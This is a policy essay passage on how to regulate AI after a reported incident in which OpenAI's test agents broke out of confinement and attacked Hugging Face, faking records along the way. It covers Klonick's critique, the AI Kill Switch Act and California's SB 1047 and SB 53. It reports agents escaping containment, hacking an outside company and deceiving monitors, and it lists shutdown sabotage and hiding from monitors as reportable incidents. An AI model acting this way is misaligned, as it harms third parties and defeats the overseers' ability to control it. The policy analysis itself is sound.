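The law professor Kate Klonick argues most directly that the choice of account distorts the law. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, written eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Klonick (2026) accepts that the attack was real and serious but objects to how OpenAI described it. In the company's version, extraordinarily capable models had broken out of confinement, so the apology also advertised them. Klonick notes that even OpenAI's offer to help Hugging Face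 turned the victim into a customer for the same models' defensive skills.

Klonick argues that if the problem is a machine that is too powerful, the obvious remedy is a kill switch. If the problem is a company that turned off its own safeguards, better remedies are mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Klonick concludes that Congress should regulate how companies contain their models. The choice matters because a poor regulatory system is hard to replace once people have built their businesses around it. Klonick's example is the law that led to cookie notices on websites.

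OpenAI's description is an example of what the historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls *criti-hype*, criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and presents them as dangers. Vinsel introduced the word in 2021, mainly to criticize academics and journalists who believed technology companies' claims about their power to manipulate people. Klonick applies it to AI companies that warn about their own products.

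The idea is useful when a company's boast is false. For example, if a social media company can't control its users' minds, both its advertisements and its alarmed critics are wrong. But most of what OpenAI claimed about its agents' abilities held up when METR investigated a month later. Klonick's remark that "someone left the door open" fits the decision to restart the tests better than the previously unknown software flaws that the agents found.

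Klonick's argument about shutdown is stronger. OpenAI had paused some of the tests only days before the attack, so a law requiring a kill switch would have required an ability the company already had.

OpenAI's story can't have inspired the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, although it helped to promote the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the bill in the week of OpenAI's admission, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI Kill Switch bill was introduced* (2026) points out that the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before the public heard of the attack. In August, Lieu's office (2026) quoted him as saying that Congress should pass the bill this year because models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies".

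A more general version of the argument could still be right, since legislators had been hearing about rogue AI for years. Nobody has tested it by giving legislators or voters the two accounts and asking which laws they would choose. The closest evidence is that people in Hou's study who read about catastrophic dangers then had less faith in safety testing. Someone who thinks tests don't work might well prefer an off switch to an audit, but Hou and colleagues did not ask about either.

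### What the Kill Switch bill contains

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) partly supports Klonick. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown.

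Klonick's best evidence is in the bill's list of incidents. A company would have to report a model that:

- sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend; or
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

All of these are things a model does, so a company that left its monitoring software off, or let a run continue after an alert, would have nothing to report until a model misbehaved.

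The list also excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't need to report the attack. Officials could answer that breaking into another company is not part of any test, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. Still, it is odd that the bill's sponsors cite an attack that the bill may not cover. The PocketOS deletion might be easier to include, because the third item covers an AI that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context".

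The penalties also emphasize shutdown more. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, while most other violations, including failing to report an incident, could cost up to $2 million.

However, several parts of the bill would help investigators who suspect the company. Officials could demand documents and testimony, which METR could not. After an emergency order, a company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, so that someone could rerun the incident with one thing changed. Ted Lieu's office describes the preserved records as a way to learn from failures. The public would learn less, because the bill exempts companies' confidential reports from freedom of information laws.

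### What people who fear misalignment ask for

Supporters of the misalignment account mostly ask for kill switches, audits and liability, which suggests that the account does not lead people to favour kill switches and neglect the other two.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", a dramatic version of the view that harm comes from machines that are too powerful. It also called for new regulators, a system of auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI.

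The next year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose main concern is catastrophic risk. It would have required both a shutdown capability and independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed in 2026) |
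|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down models | Required | Not required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Independent safety audits | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| New liability for harm | Yes, in lawsuits by the state | No, only fines | No, only fines |

In California, the kill switch and the audits were introduced together and later dropped together. This suggests that the choice of remedies depended more on how much regulation companies and the governor would accept than on whether people blamed machines or institutions.

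SB 53 also partly addresses Klonick's complaint that most AI rules ignore what companies do with models internally. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. Its incident-reporting requirement is narrower. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the relevant clause is the one that applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. That clause exempts only tests designed to provoke such deception, whereas the Kill Switch bill would exempt all structured testing. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the attack could have fallen under California's clause if the agents' faked records were serious enough.

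Congress has since moved closer to Klonick's list. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

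The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm outsiders. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. The liability rule is one of the remedies Klonick prefers, and the limit on growth makes sense only if powerful models are themselves dangerous. The drafters evidently saw no need to choose between the two accounts. (Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI.)

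People who share the misalignment account can also disagree about how strict the law should be. Anthropic has warned about misaligned AI since its founding, but unlike the safety advocates who share its fear of what a model might do, it would have to obey the law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

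### An accident investigator for AI

Some reformers want a permanent body to investigate AI accidents, modeled on the NTSB, which examined the Uber crash. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017. Such a body would not have to decide in advance whether the machine or the company was at fault. After the Hugging Face attack, an investigator with legal powers but no case to win could have combined METR's study of the agents with California's study of the company.

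The NTSB also separates cause from blame. It can't fine anyone or write regulations, only recommend changes, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies and their staff therefore risk less by being frank. But injured people have to prove their cases in other ways, so an investigator of this kind would have to exist alongside the liability rules Klonick wants.

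In 2022 the United States government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which applied some of the NTSB's approach to computer security. The following year, hackers linked to China read the emails of senior American officials through Microsoft's online service. Although the hackers had planned and carried out the attack, the board also examined Microsoft. In 2024 it reported that a series of avoidable errors had let the hackers in and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. This is an encouraging sign that investigators can still scrutinize an organization that failed to stop a capable attacker, whether human or artificial.

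The board's design had weaknesses that a body investigating AI harm could avoid. It had no power to demand documents, so it depended on companies' cooperation. It also belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The NTSB, by contrast, has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975.
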